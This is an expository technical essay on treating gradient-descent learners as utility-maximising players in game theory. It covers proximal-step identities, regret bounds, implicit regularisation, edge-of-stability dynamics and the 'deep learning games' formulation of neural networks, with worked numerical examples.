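# Modelling gradient-based learners as utility-maximising agents in games

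## What it means to treat a learner as a player

Gradient descent is the usual method for training neural networks. A computer scores the network's outputs with a number called the loss, which is high when the outputs are bad. It then slightly changes the network's internal numbers in the direction that lowers the loss fastest, and repeats this many thousands of times. Game theory studies decision makers, called players, whose results depend on one another's choices. It assumes that each player tries to make a number, called its utility, as large as possible. Researchers often model learning systems as such players when the systems affect one another or their surroundings, for instance when two networks train against each other or when a forecast changes the thing it forecasts. They do this because game theory already has theorems about players that maximise a utility.

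The model is easy to set up but also easy to over-interpret. "The learner maximises a utility" might mean that each update increases the utility a little, that each update is the best one available, that training settles only where no improvement is left, or that the learner plans ahead. Even for a learner with a single parameter, some of these claims can be true while others are false.

### The learner and the game

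A supervised learner takes an input x (a photograph, say) and returns an output f(θ, x), where θ stands for its parameters, the adjustable numbers that fix how it turns inputs into outputs. The training data pair each input with a target, such as the correct label. The loss L(θ) measures how far the outputs fall from the targets, on average over the data. The gradient ∇L(θ) is a list of slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope gives the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter rises. A gradient step with step size η moves against those slopes:

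θ′ = θ − η∇L(θ)

A gradient-based learner is the function f together with this rule for changing θ.

*The Confluence of Networks, Games and Learning* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2021) defines a game in a standard way, as a set of players, a set of actions for each player, and a utility function for each player that takes everyone's actions and returns a number. A player's strategy is either one fixed action or a probability distribution over actions.

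The basic translation makes the learner the player, its parameters the strategy, and the loss with its sign reversed the utility:

u(θ) = −L(θ)

With several learners, each player i has its own parameters θᵢ and its own loss Lᵢ, which may depend on every player's parameters. Its utility is uᵢ = −Lᵢ, so gradient descent on the loss is the same as gradient ascent on the utility. *Online convex optimization and no-regret learning* (2018) uses the same change of sign when it describes an agent that moves along the negative gradient of its loss.

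Game theorists often use a utility only to record how a player ranks outcomes. As long as nobody randomises and the loss L is never negative, −L and −L² describe the same player, since they rank all parameter settings identically. A gradient-based learner treats them differently, because the slope of L² is 2L times the slope of L, so the steps are longer where the loss is high. The ranking alone therefore does not determine what the learner does. The scale of the utility also matters, though changing the step size η can offset a change in scale. Multiplying the loss by ten and dividing η by ten leaves the learner's behaviour unchanged.

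### A gradient step as an exact maximiser

There is a well-known sense in which every gradient step maximises something exactly. Stand at θ and replace the utility by the straight-line approximation that its slope gives. Then charge for movement, at a price that grows with the square of the distance. The player picks the point z that maximises

u(θ) + ⟨∇u(θ), z − θ⟩ − ‖z − θ‖²/(2η)

where the angle brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. Setting the derivative with respect to z to zero gives ∇u(θ) = (z − θ)/η, so z = θ + η∇u(θ). That is the gradient step. The expression curves downward in every direction, so this z is its only maximiser. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states the identity in its loss form, as a trade-off between staying close to the present parameters and lowering the linearised loss. The step size acts as a price: a small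 η makes movement expensive.

The identity holds whenever the loss has a gradient at θ, the parameters can take any value, and distance is Euclidean. The loss need not be convex, and η can be any positive number, including step sizes that make training fail. If the parameters have to stay inside a convex set, the maximiser is the gradient step followed by a projection back to the nearest allowed point.

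That generality is suspicious because someone chose the moving cost to make the gradient step the exact maximiser. A different cost would make a different training method the maximiser. *Muon is Not That Special* (2026) writes the identity for an arbitrary norm, meaning any way of measuring the size of a move. The spectral norm, which measures a weight matrix by the most it can stretch a vector, yields Muon, a recent optimiser for neural networks. *MuonIO* (2026), which credits the general result to Bernstein and Newhouse, recovers ordinary gradient descent from the Frobenius norm, the Euclidean length of all the matrix entries written as one list. For probability distributions, *Linear Coupling* (2014) contrasts a squared-distance cost with one based on entropy, and the two produce different updates from the same gradient.

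*An Exploration of Non-Euclidean Gradient Descent* (2025) proves that each update of the widely used optimiser Adam is a steepest-descent step in two different ways, once with a hard limit on the size of the move and once with a penalty on it. In both cases, the norm that measures the move's size contains Adam's own running averages of past gradients, so the measure of distance changes from one iteration to the next. A player whose measure of distance changes at each step in just the way that makes its latest move optimal is a maximiser only in a weak sense.

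The same holds for any uphill move d, meaning one for which ⟨∇u(θ), d⟩ is positive. Some positive definite matrix P satisfies Pd = ∇u(θ), so d is the exact optimum for a player who maximises linearised utility minus a penalty of ½ΔᵀPΔ on each move Δ. If we know that an update maximises linearised utility minus some such quadratic penalty, we therefore learn only that the update points uphill.

Moving costs can have empirical content when someone can measure them independently. Attouch and Soubeyran (2009) modelled decision makers who face frictions and move only when a move is worth its cost, and used this to revisit the old economic hypothesis that people act "as if" they optimised. An economist could in principle measure what it costs a firm to switch suppliers. But no one incurs a cost of ‖z − θ‖²/(2η) when a network's weights change, and the only evidence for that cost is the step it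 is meant to explain.

### When a step raises utility

Whether a gradient step raises the real utility, and not just the straight-line stand-in, depends on how quickly the slope changes. Call the loss smooth if its curvature has an upper limit β, where curvature means the second derivative in whichever direction it is largest. A standard bound then says how far the straight line can mislead:

L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − βη/2)‖∇L(θ)‖²

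The bracket is positive when the step size η is below 2/β, where β is the largest curvature of the smooth loss. Every gradient step then lowers the loss and raises the utility, unless the gradient is already zero. The loss need not be convex. The guaranteed improvement is largest at η = 1/β.

For example, suppose a learner has one parameter and the loss L(θ) = ½(θ − 3)², and starts at θ = 0. The loss there is 4.5 and the slope is −3. The curvature is 1 everywhere, so the critical step size is 2.

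| Step size η | New θ | Utility on the straight line | Moving cost | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | −3.6 | 0.45 | −3.645 |
| 1 | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 13.5 | 9 | −4.5 |
| 2.5 | 7.5 | 18 | 11.25 | −10.125 |

With η = 0.1 the loss falls from 4.5 to 3.645, but with η = 2.5 it rises to 10.125. In every row the step exactly maximises the straight-line utility minus the moving cost. In the last row, however, the straight-line utility is 18, though the true utility can never exceed 0.

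The failure comes from the linearisation, not from the moving cost. A player that weighed the same cost, with η = 2.5, against its true utility would maximise −½(z − 3)² − z²/5, move to about 2.14 and reduce the loss to about 0.37. Such a player can never make itself worse off, because it can always stay put and incur no moving cost. Optimisation theorists call its move a proximal step. Gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point, which takes less computation.

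In one dimension with constant curvature, the threshold is exact, and any step size above 2/β makes the objective worse at every step. With more parameters, a step size below the threshold is sufficient for improvement but not necessary, since a step can overshoot along one steep direction and gain more along the others than it loses there. In much neural-network training, the loss does not fall at every step.

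### Four senses of "maximises"

A better response is a change of strategy that raises a player's utility while the other players' strategies stay fixed. This is the weakest reading of "maximises", and the one gradient descent most often satisfies. In gradient play, each player repeatedly moves along the gradient of its own utility with respect to its own strategy. Li and colleagues introduce it as a replacement for the search for a maximiser, with the player looking instead for a better response along the gradient direction. The search succeeds when the step-size condition holds, with β now the curvature of the player's own loss in its own parameters. The requirement that the other strategies stay fixed matters because, if all players move at once, each can make a better response to the others' previous strategies and all of them can still end up worse off.

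A best response is a strategy that does at least as well as any other available strategy when the other players' strategies stay fixed. In the example, the best response is θ = 3, and a gradient step from 0 reaches it only when η = 1. With η = 0.1, each step closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so θ is about 1.95 after ten steps and never reaches 3 in a finite number of steps. In a real network, the best response would be the global minimum of the loss, which can't be located from the gradient at one point. The moving-cost identity lets one call each gradient step a best response, but only in a game with a different utility that changes whenever θ does. Anyone who claims that a learner best-responds at every step should say which utility they mean.

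The next interpretation concerns where training stops. Gradient descent stops at a critical point, a parameter setting where the gradient is zero. This may be a minimum of the loss, a maximum or a saddle (a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by deviating alone. For a lone learner, this is a global minimum of the loss. A local Nash equilibrium is a weaker notion, in which no player gains by a small deviation alone. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* (2020) gives two necessary conditions for it: each player's loss has zero slope with respect to that player's own strategy, and its curvature there is not negative. If the slope is zero and the curvature is strictly positive, the point is a local Nash equilibrium called a differential Nash equilibrium. According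 to *On Gradient-Based Learning in Continuous Games* (2018), all local Nash equilibria are of this kind in almost all games with smooth losses.

Gradient play uses only the slope of each player's utility in its own strategy. If each utility is concave in that strategy (an upside-down bowl, with no local peaks to get stuck on), a joint strategy where all these slopes vanish is a Nash equilibrium. Without concavity, this need not hold. *On the Characterization of Local Nash Equilibria in Continuous Games* (2014) points out that gradient play need not converge to local Nash equilibria. It can also converge to a point that is not one. Suppose one player chooses x with loss −½x² + 2xy, and the other chooses y with loss y² − 2xy. If both take gradient steps with a common step size below 0.5, they spiral in to x = y = 0 from any start. But when y = 0, the first player's loss is −½x², which is highest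 at x = 0, so moving x in either direction would lower it.

Potential games are the main class in which this does not happen. A game is a potential game if there is a single function Φ of everyone's strategies such that, whenever one player changes strategy alone, its utility changes by the same amount as Φ. The simplest example is a team whose members share one utility. In any potential game, a player who raises its own utility by changing strategy alone also raises Φ, and gradient play with a common step size is equivalent to a single learner doing gradient ascent on Φ. Li and colleagues report that a gradient-based learning rule for games with finitely many actions always converges to the set of Nash equilibria when the game has a potential. The game with x and y has no potential, because that would require the two utilities to have the same mixed second derivative, and theirs are −2 and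 2.

The most demanding reading of "maximises" requires foresight, meaning that the learner takes into account how its present choice will change later data or other players' later choices. Plain gradient descent has no term for this, because the gradient measures how the loss would change if θ moved while the data and everyone else's parameters stayed the same. *Stability of Gradient Learning Dynamics in Continuous Games* calls gradient-based learning a natural rule for "myopic players". The imaginary player who incurs a penalty for moving is also myopic, since it weighs the gain from each move against the penalty for that move and ignores that the next move will start where this one ends.

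### Regret

All of these senses look at single steps or at end points. Another way to judge a player is to add up its results over a whole run and compare the total with what one fixed strategy would have earned. Regret is how much more the player would have earned with the best fixed strategy in hindsight. In terms of losses, if the learner plays x₁, x₂, … and meets the loss functions f₁, f₂, …, its regret after T rounds is

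R(T) = Σ fₜ(xₜ) − minₓ Σ fₜ(x)

The losses can change from round to round, and the learner must choose xₜ before it sees fₜ. *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (Hazan, 2019) describes this as a structured repeated game between the learner and an adversary that picks the losses.

Zinkevich (2003), in *Online Convex Programming and Generalized Infinitesimal Gradient Ascent*, proved the basic guarantee. The learner takes a gradient step on the loss it has just seen and, if the step leaves the allowed set, returns to the nearest allowed point. The allowed set must be closed, bounded and convex, with some largest distance D between two of its points. Each loss must be convex, with gradients no longer than some number G. With a step size of 1/√t in round t, regret is then at most

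D²√T/2 + (√T − ½)G²

For D = G = 1 and 10,000 rounds, this comes to 149.5, or about 0.015 a round. The total grows only like √T, so the average tends to zero. *Less Regret via Online Conditioning* (2010) explains that in the long run the learner's average loss is as good as that of any fixed point in the set. Kakade, in *Online Convex Programming and Gradient Descent*, stresses that the set-up makes no statistical assumption about the losses, which can come from an opponent or from nature. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) notes that the learner does not need to know D or G in advance.

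The first step of the proof uses convexity. Let x* be the best fixed strategy in hindsight. If fₜ is convex and the learner does worse than x* in round t, then a step against the gradient of fₜ has a component that points towards x*. Each such round therefore moves the learner closer to x*, apart from a small error of order ηₜ²G². The distance to x* starts at no more than D and cannot fall below zero, so the number of such rounds is limited. Hazan also shows that no algorithm can improve on the order DG√T in the worst case, even when the losses are drawn from a fixed distribution. If the loss is not convex, a step against the gradient may lead away from x*, and the argument fails. The loss of a neural network is not convex in its parameters, so the theorem does not cover ordinary deep learning.

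A player can have low regret without best-responding, and best-responding to the past can even produce high regret. Suppose a player chooses x between −1 and 1, starts at 0, and then always picks whatever would have been best over all earlier rounds. The losses are x/2, −x, x, −x and so on. After the first round the best choice in hindsight is −1, which loses 1 in the second round. The best choice is then 1, which loses 1 in the third. The player keeps losing 1 in every later round, while staying at 0 would lose nothing. Gradient descent with shrinking steps changes x less and less in response to each loss, and its average loss tends to zero.

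Zinkevich applied the theorem to repeated games, where it makes gradient ascent "universally consistent", meaning that its average regret tends to zero whatever the other players do. This does not prove that the learner plays the game well, because regret compares strategies on the losses that actually occurred, not on those that would have occurred had the learner behaved differently. Suppose two players can each share or grab. Both earn 3 if both share and 1 if both grab, while a lone grabber earns 5 and the other player 0. The opponent starts by sharing and then copies the learner's previous move. A learner that grabs every time earns 1 a round from the second round on, and its regret is zero, because sharing against an opponent that grabs would have earned 0. A player with foresight would share every time and earn 3 a round, because the opponent would keep sharing too.

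## What gradient descent maximises when steps are large and data are noisy

A single learner with loss L and utility u = −L is the simplest test of translating losses into utilities. In practice, people train networks with steps too large to guarantee that each one raises u, and they compute each gradient from a small random sample of the data, called a batch. Several researchers have worked out which function such a learner climbs instead of −L.

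### The modified loss

If the steps were infinitely small, gradient descent would trace a smooth curve called the gradient flow, which obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). The loss never rises along this curve. A step of finite size leaves the curve because it follows a straight line while the gradient changes along the way. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, looked for a different loss whose gradient flow passes closer to the points that gradient descent visits.

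They used backward error analysis, which treats an approximate solution of one equation as a more accurate solution of a slightly different one. Write f = −∇L for the velocity of the flow, and look for a corrected velocity f + ηg. A Taylor expansion puts the corrected flow, after time η, at

θ + ηf + η²(g + ½f′f) + terms of order η³

where f′ is the matrix of derivatives of f. The gradient step lands at θ + ηf, so the two agree up to order η² if g = −½f′f. Because f = −∇L, the matrix f′ is −H, where H holds the second derivatives of L. This gives g = −½H∇L. The gradient of ‖∇L‖² is 2H∇L, so g = −¼∇‖∇L‖², and the corrected velocity points straight down a modified loss:

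L̃(θ) = L(θ) + (η/4)‖∇L(θ)‖²

One gradient step differs from the flow on L by order η², and from the flow on L̃ by order η³. Barrett and Dherin call the extra term in L̃ implicit gradient regularisation. A regulariser is a penalty that steers training towards some solutions over others, and this one is implicit because nobody added it to the loss.

For the loss L = ½θ² and step size η = 0.1, the gradient is θ, so one step of gradient descent multiplies θ by 0.9. Gradient flow on L for time η multiplies θ by e^(−0.1), or 0.9048. The modified loss is 0.525θ², with gradient 1.05θ, and its flow over the same time multiplies θ by e^(−0.105), or 0.9003. The correction therefore removes more than nine tenths of the gap between the flow and the discrete step.

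The modified loss L̃ works much less well for large steps. When η is between 1 and 2 in this example, each step jumps over the minimum and changes the sign of θ, though the loss still falls. No modified loss can reproduce this jump, because a smooth flow along a line cannot cross a resting point. At η = 2.5 gradient descent diverges, while the flow on L̃ converges quickly to the minimum.

Barrett and Dherin assume a smooth loss, gradients computed on the full data set, and a step size below a bound that they do not calculate. Their experiments suggested that this range overlaps substantially with the step sizes people use. But in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024) found that the modified flow was only slightly more accurate than the plain one while training was stable, and that it failed in the oscillating phase, where most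 of the discrepancy arises.

Even where the correction holds, the corrected utility may not determine which solution training reaches. Barrett and Dherin studied a model with two parameters, a and b, that predicts y as abx. With one data point, every pair with ab = y/x fits perfectly. The modified loss is L multiplied by 1 + (η/2)x²(a² + b²), so if two settings have the same nonzero L, the one with the smaller a² + b² has the lower modified loss. Larger step sizes did lead to solutions with smaller a² + b². But all the perfect solutions have a modified loss of zero, so the corrected utility ranks them equally. The step size affects which one training reaches only by changing the path that training takes.

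### Random batches

For random batches, *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) derives a separate modified loss for each step, built from the examples in that step's batch, so the player would get a new utility at every step. Chaudhari and Soatto (2017), in *Stochastic gradient descent performs variational inference, converges to limit cycles*, looked instead for a single function that describes the learner's long-run behaviour.

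They replace the discrete updates with a continuous process that combines a downhill drift with random noise:

dθ = −∇L dt + √(2T·D(θ)) dW

Here W is Brownian motion, D is the covariance matrix of the gradients of single examples, and T = η/(2b) for batch size b. They assume that the distribution of θ converges to a unique long-run distribution ρ, and define a potential Φ = −T log ρ, which is low where the learner spends most of its time. The process lowers E[Φ] − TH, where E[Φ] is the average of Φ over the current distribution of θ and H is that distribution's entropy, a measure of how spread out it is.

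Any positive distribution has a potential of this kind, so we learn little from the existence of Φ. We learn more from the fact that Φ coincides with L only if the noise is equally strong in every direction. Suppose L = ½(θ₁² + θ₂²), and the noise has variance 1 along θ₁ and 4 along θ₂. Then Φ = ½θ₁² + ⅛θ₂². The loss is 0.5 at (1, 0) and 1.125 at (0, 1.5), but the potential is 0.5 at (1, 0) and about 0.28 at (0, 1.5). The learner is therefore more often near (0, 1.5), even though the loss is higher there.

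The drift also has a part that does not descend Φ. Chaudhari and Soatto assume that this part has zero divergence, meaning that it neither concentrates nor disperses probability. Under this assumption it runs along the contours of Φ, and they conclude that the most likely paths are closed loops. For a quadratic loss with constant noise, this circulation appears whenever the main directions of the noise do not line up with those of the curvature. A function of θ alone cannot keep increasing around a closed loop, so this part of the motion does not maximise any fixed utility.

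Their evidence for uneven noise is good. In small image classifiers, the rank of D was between 0.3% and 2% of its dimension, so the noise was confined to a small share of the directions. The evidence for loops is weaker. They trained one small network for 100,000 passes through the data and found slow periodic components in the changes of its weights, but a slow drift that had not yet died out could leave a similar trace. They also give an example that circles a saddle point, but they chose its vector field by hand, and the field has a rotating part that the gradient of a loss cannot have, so the example is not a case of training.

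It is also unclear how far Φ depends on the training settings. Chaudhari and Soatto state that Φ depends only on the architecture and the data set, but also that the gap between its critical points and those of L grows in proportion to η/b. Since L does not depend on η or b, a growing gap would mean that Φ does. Their theory describes the distribution after training has settled, but they acknowledge that people train deep networks for only a few passes through the data.

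### The edge of stability

Even without batch noise, large steps can make the utility fall on some steps. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks on full-data gradients and tracked the sharpness, which is the largest curvature of the loss in any direction. The sharpness tended to rise until it reached 2/η, where a step is no longer guaranteed to lower the loss. On a quadratic loss with sharpness above that level, the parameters would swing ever more widely. In the networks, the swings grew and the loss spiked, but training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or just above 2/η, and the loss rose and fell from step to step but kept falling over longer periods.

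The pattern appeared in eleven small networks trained on a subset of CIFAR-10, a standard set of labelled images, and in a transformer trained on text. Avoiding it would have made training much slower. For one standard image network, a step size small enough to keep training stable throughout would have needed at least 16,622 steps, whereas η = 0.16 took 329.

The same researchers also tried setting the step size at each step to one over the current sharpness, which ensures that the loss falls every time. This did much worse than a fixed step size that often raised the loss, so a learner that makes a better response at every step can end up well behind one that does not.

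With random batches, the sharpness does not always settle at a fixed value. But the average effect of an update was again sometimes to raise the loss and sometimes to lower it, while a smaller step or a larger batch would have lowered it consistently.

### Averaging out the swings

Gradient descent on L(x, y) = ½yx² − 0.02y with step size η = 0.1 shows why training survives large steps. The loss surface is a valley with its floor along x = 0. As y grows, the floor gets lower but the walls get steeper, because the curvature across the valley is y. Each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.1y and adds 0.1(0.02 − ½x²) to y. Near the floor, y slowly increases. Once y passes 20, which is 2/η, any small nonzero x changes sign at each step and grows. When x is more than 0.2 from the floor, y starts to fall, and the swings in x shrink once y is back below 20.

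If the learner starts at x = 0.2 and y = 20, it jumps between x = 0.2 and x = −0.2 forever. The loss is 0 at both points, and neither is a critical point of the loss. The lowest loss between them is −0.4, and it would be lower still if y rose.

Cohen, Damian and colleagues turned this mechanism into a general account, building on earlier work by Damian and others. When the learner swings across a valley, the first-order effects of the swings cancel on average, but a third-order term in the expansion of the loss remains and pushes towards lower sharpness. With one swinging direction, the average position follows what they call a central flow:

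dθ/dt = −η[∇L + ½σ²∇S]

where S is the sharpness and σ² is the mean squared size of the swings. They set σ² to the one value that holds S at 2/η. In the valley example this is 0.04, which matches swings of 0.2. The result is a gradient flow on the original loss that stays where S ≤ 2/η and slides along the boundary when it gets there.

They prove that the loss never rises along this flow. The loss at the actual parameters is higher on average by σ²/η, because the learner is on the valley walls. In the example this is 0.4, exactly the difference in loss between the two points and the valley floor. So −L still works as a utility for the average position if the available strategies are limited to those with sharpness at most 2/η.

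The derivation of the flow is informal, and the evidence for it comes from experiments on six small architectures. The flow stayed much closer to the real training path than plain gradient flow did, but it was less accurate with very large steps, and often with networks whose functions have kinks. It covers only gradients computed on the full dataset.

### Adam and related optimisers

Adam divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its gradients, and adds momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps. RMSProp is Adam without momentum. Cohen, Damian and colleagues first analysed a version of RMSProp with one step size for all parameters. Its actual step size settles, on average, at 2/S, the largest stable value for the current sharpness, S. The step size the user chooses then affects only how strongly the swings push towards low sharpness.

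A higher setting therefore often slows training at first but speeds it up later, once the learner has reached flatter regions where larger steps are stable. The flow made slower progress in the long run when the researchers removed its push towards flatness. The update rule contains no estimate of later steps, so this long-run benefit does not come from foresight.

A utility is also harder to find for RMSProp. The flow for the simplified version is not a gradient flow, and the researchers note that it does not immediately suggest any quantity that always falls. For full RMSProp, they show that the step sizes, once settled, solve a separate optimisation problem. One term in that problem favours large steps, and another penalises rapid falls in the loss, which slows training. Slowing the fall in loss would be a strange aim for a player whose utility is −L.

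Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, extended central flows to momentum and Adam, and report that the flows track real training from the stable phase into the oscillating one. They also describe plain gradient descent with a function of two variables, the midpoint m between consecutive positions and the half-swing δ:

Ψ(m, δ) = ½[L(m + δ) + L(m − δ)] − ‖δ‖²/η

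The midpoint moves to lower Ψ and the swing moves to raise it, so a game theorist could describe this one learner as two players with opposed utilities, neither of which is −L. In the valley example, where the midpoint is on the floor at height y and the swing across it is a, Ψ equals a²(y/2 − 10) − 0.02y, and its derivatives with respect to y and a are both zero at y = 20 and a = 0.2.

### A corrected utility, or a description of the algorithm

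The case for treating a corrected utility as the learner's real one is that the corrections have predictable effects. Barrett and Dherin expected that if the implicit squared-gradient penalty was helping, adding it to the loss explicitly would improve test accuracy, and it did. Central flows predict whole training curves, which −L alone does not.

But *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) points out that a full-data step leaves no residual when compared with −η∇L, and that the correction appears only when the step is compared with the continuous flow. Nearly the same path can be described as a player moving in finite steps on L or as one moving smoothly on L̃.

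Preferences are useful in economics largely because they stay fixed when circumstances change, but the corrected utilities change with the step size and the choice of optimiser. When Cohen, Kaur and colleagues cut the step size η from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of training, the sharpness immediately began to rise again, and the apparent aversion to sharpness above 200 disappeared. By their formulas, the sharpness should level off at 2/η without momentum. With a momentum setting of 0.9, the level is 3.8/η for Polyak's version and about 1.36/η for Nesterov's.

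The second reading, that these utilities describe the algorithm, therefore seems better. For full-data training, we can also keep the original utility, −L, by treating 2/η as a budget for sharpness. A larger step size shrinks the budget and changes where the learner ends up without changing its utility, just as a shopper with less money buys different things without a change in taste. The budget binds only on average, since the actual parameters keep crossing the limit. This approach fails with random batches, because the sharpness has no fixed ceiling and uneven noise can change which parameter settings the learner visits most without changing the loss function.

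## A neural network as a game among its units

A neural network consists of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, applies a fixed activation function, and passes the result on. A single player who chose every weight would face a loss that is not convex, so most theorems about equilibrium and regret would not apply. Several researchers have therefore divided the weights among many players, usually one for each unit, whose separate problems are simpler. Schuurmans and Zinkevich (2016) worked out a detailed game of this kind in *Deep Learning Games*. Some of their players exactly maximise a utility in every round of training, but those players do not choose the weights.

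### A game for a single layer

They begin with a model that has no hidden units. An input xₜ gives the output z = θxₜ, where θ is a matrix of weights, and the loss ℓₜ(z) on that example is convex in z. Two players move at the same time. The protagonist chooses θ. For each training example, the antagonist chooses a straight line that never rises above the loss:

aₜ·z + bₜ ≤ ℓₜ(z) for every z

The antagonist's utility is the height of these lines at the protagonist's outputs, averaged over the examples. The protagonist's utility is the negative of this average.

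By their Theorem 1, if θ and the antagonist's lines form a Nash equilibrium, then θ is a global minimum of the training loss. Conversely, every global minimum forms an equilibrium with some set of the antagonist's lines. The theorem requires the loss to be convex in z, and a companion theorem covers weights constrained to a convex set.

The result is easiest to see when the loss is differentiable. At any given output, the tangent is the highest line that stays below the loss curve, so it is the antagonist's best response. The protagonist's utility is then a linear function of θ with slope −∇L(θ). If θ can take any value, this function has a maximum only when its slope is zero. An equilibrium therefore requires ∇L(θ) = 0, and a convex loss has zero gradient only at a global minimum.

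The earlier one-parameter learner, which has loss ½(θ − 3)² and starts at θ = 0, can be treated as a model with one training point, x = 1. The antagonist plays the tangent −3z + 4.5, so the protagonist's utility is 3θ − 4.5. At θ = 0 this equals the true loss with its sign reversed, and its slope of 3 gives the direction that gradient descent would follow. But the protagonist has no finite best response, because its utility keeps rising with θ, even past the minimum of the true loss at θ = 3. At θ = 3 the tangent is flat, so the protagonist's utility is 0 whatever it plays, and the equilibrium holds only because the protagonist is indifferent.

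This is the straight line from the identity for a gradient step, but without the penalty on distance, so only the protagonist's learning rule can limit how far θ moves. If θ must stay between −10 and 10 and the two players take turns best-responding, θ goes from 0 to 10 and then alternates between −10 and 10 forever.

### One player for each unit

In a deep network, a unit's weights affect the final output through activation functions. Schuurmans and Zinkevich handle these functions by adding more players. Each unit after the inputs gets its own protagonist, who chooses the weights on that unit's incoming connections. One antagonist again chooses lines below the loss. Every unit, including the inputs, also gets a player called a zanni, named after the servants of old Italian comedy. For each training example, the zanni chooses a straight line that never rises above the unit's activation function.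 A digit classifier with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 1,024 units and ten outputs thus has 2,058 protagonists, 2,842 zannis and one antagonist.

A zanni's utility on an example is the height of its line at the unit's input. This input is the weighted sum of the utilities of the zannis at the units that feed into that unit, so the zannis' utilities take the place of the units' outputs. The protagonists all share one utility, which is the negative of the antagonist's.

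A zanni that maximises only its own number picks the tangent to the activation function, which gives the unit's true output. If it shared the protagonists' utility instead, it would choose a line far below the activation function whenever a lower output from its unit would reduce the loss, and the game would no longer represent the network.

For any fixed weights θ, the zannis and the antagonist have exactly one set of strategies in which they all best-respond. The protagonists' utility is then −L(θ), with gradient −∇L(θ). With the other players' strategies fixed, this utility is affine in each protagonist's own weights. By Theorem 4, the players are at a Nash equilibrium exactly when the zannis and the antagonist play these best responses and θ is a KKT point. A KKT point is either a critical point or a point on the boundary of the allowed set where the downhill direction points straight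 out of the set. If the weights are unconstrained, the equilibria correspond one to one with the critical points.

The theorem assumes that the network has no cycles, that the loss is convex in the output and never negative, and that any constraint on the weights applies to each unit separately. The activation functions must be convex and differentiable. A tangent to a non-convex activation could cross the function, and the zanni could not play that line. Schuurmans and Zinkevich extend the theory to smooth non-convex activations and to convolutional networks, where many units share the same weights and one player controls all the copies. They exclude the widely used rectifier, max(0, z), because it has a kink at zero, though a smooth curve can approximate it arbitrarily closely.

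### Backpropagation as a set of best responses

Backpropagation, the standard way to compute a network's gradient, runs forward to find each unit's output, then backward to multiply together the slopes of the loss and the activation functions. In the game, the forward pass finds where each tangent touches its curve, and the backward pass multiplies the slopes of those tangents. Backpropagation therefore computes the best responses of the zannis and the antagonist and combines them into a straight-line utility for each protagonist.

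Take a network with one hidden unit. The input is 1, the hidden unit has weight p and activation function z², the output unit multiplies the result by q, and the loss is ½(z − 1)². With p = 1 and q = 2, the hidden unit outputs 1, the network outputs 2 and the loss is 0.5. The hidden unit's zanni plays 2z − 1, the tangent to z² at 1. The antagonist plays z − 1.5, the tangent to the loss at 2. Together these lines give the protagonists the utility

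1.5 − q(2p − 1)

Its slope is −4 in p and −1 in q. Differentiating −½(qp² − 1)² directly gives the same two numbers.

Formally, all the players move at once, so a zanni cannot see the weights it has to respond to. Schuurmans and Zinkevich imagine that each zanni has a copy of every protagonist's algorithm and works out the weights itself. In practice, a program calculates the weights first.

The players that exactly maximise their utility compute a new tangent each round and learn nothing from earlier rounds. The protagonists keep their weights from one round to the next, and the game does not require them to best-respond.

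### Equilibria that are bad solutions

For one layer, every equilibrium is a global minimum, but for a deep network the equilibria include every critical point, however high its loss. The smallest example has an input of 1 and two linear units with weights p and q, so that the output is pq. The target is 1 and the loss is ½(pq − 1)². At p = q = 0 the output is 0 and the loss is 0.5. Changing either weight alone leaves the output at 0, because the other weight is still zero. Neither player gains by moving alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, even though the two players share a utility and have no conflict of interest. If both weights moved to 0.5, the loss would fall to about 0.28, and if both moved to 1 it would fall to zero.

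The network with the z² activation has another equilibrium at p = 0 and q = 1, where the output is again 0 and the loss 0.5. This time the hidden unit alone could bring the loss to zero by moving p to 1. But the zanni's tangent to z² at 0 is the constant 0, so the hidden unit's protagonist gets the same utility for every p. This makes the point an equilibrium of the deep learning game, even though the true loss has a local maximum in p there. It would not be an equilibrium if the hidden unit's utility were the negative of the true loss.

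The equilibria match the critical points exactly because the players' utilities, like the gradient, leave out how the slope would change if the player moved. Theorem 4 is correct, but an equilibrium in this game is weak evidence that any unit has done well.

Schuurmans and Zinkevich expect training to end almost certainly at a local minimum rather than a saddle point, citing earlier work on gradient descent. In the network with output pq, gradient descent with small steps reaches p = q = 0 only from starting points where p = −q exactly. From anywhere else near zero, it moves away. This depends on how gradient descent moves, not on the definition of an equilibrium.

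### Regret matching as a training method

Protagonists that do not best-respond need another rule for choosing their actions. Game theorists solve large two-player zero-sum games by having two low-regret algorithms play each other. This works because if each player's average regret is at most ε/2, their average strategies form an ε-equilibrium. Schuurmans and Zinkevich tried such algorithms as training methods and had the most success with regret matching, a simple procedure from economics.

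The method first limits the weights so that their absolute values sum to at most a bound β. Each corner of the allowed set puts β or −β on one input and zero on all the others. For each corner, the method keeps a running total of how much more the player would have gained by always playing that corner. It then plays an average of the corners with positive totals, weighted in proportion to those totals. The method has no step size. A corner whose total is zero or negative is left out of the average, so many of the network's weights can end up at exactly zero.

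In the example with loss ½(θ − 3)² and θ between −10 and 10, the corners are 10 and −10. If the player starts with equal weight on both, regret matching gives successive θ values of 0, 10, −5.71, 3.94, 3.06 and 3.01. A player who instead best-responds to each tangent jumps between 10 and −10 forever. Regret matching settles because each new tangent counts for less against the accumulated totals.

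Schuurmans and Zinkevich first experimented with one-layer models, which they trained on synthetic data (100 points in ten dimensions, with 100 repeats) and on MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 training images of handwritten digits. They compared regret matching with projected gradient descent and exponential weights, another low-regret method. Neither did better than regret matching, even with tuned step sizes, which they had not expected. They doubted that the result would carry over to sparse problems with very many inputs, because the regret bound for regret matching grows with the square root of the number of inputs rather than its logarithm.

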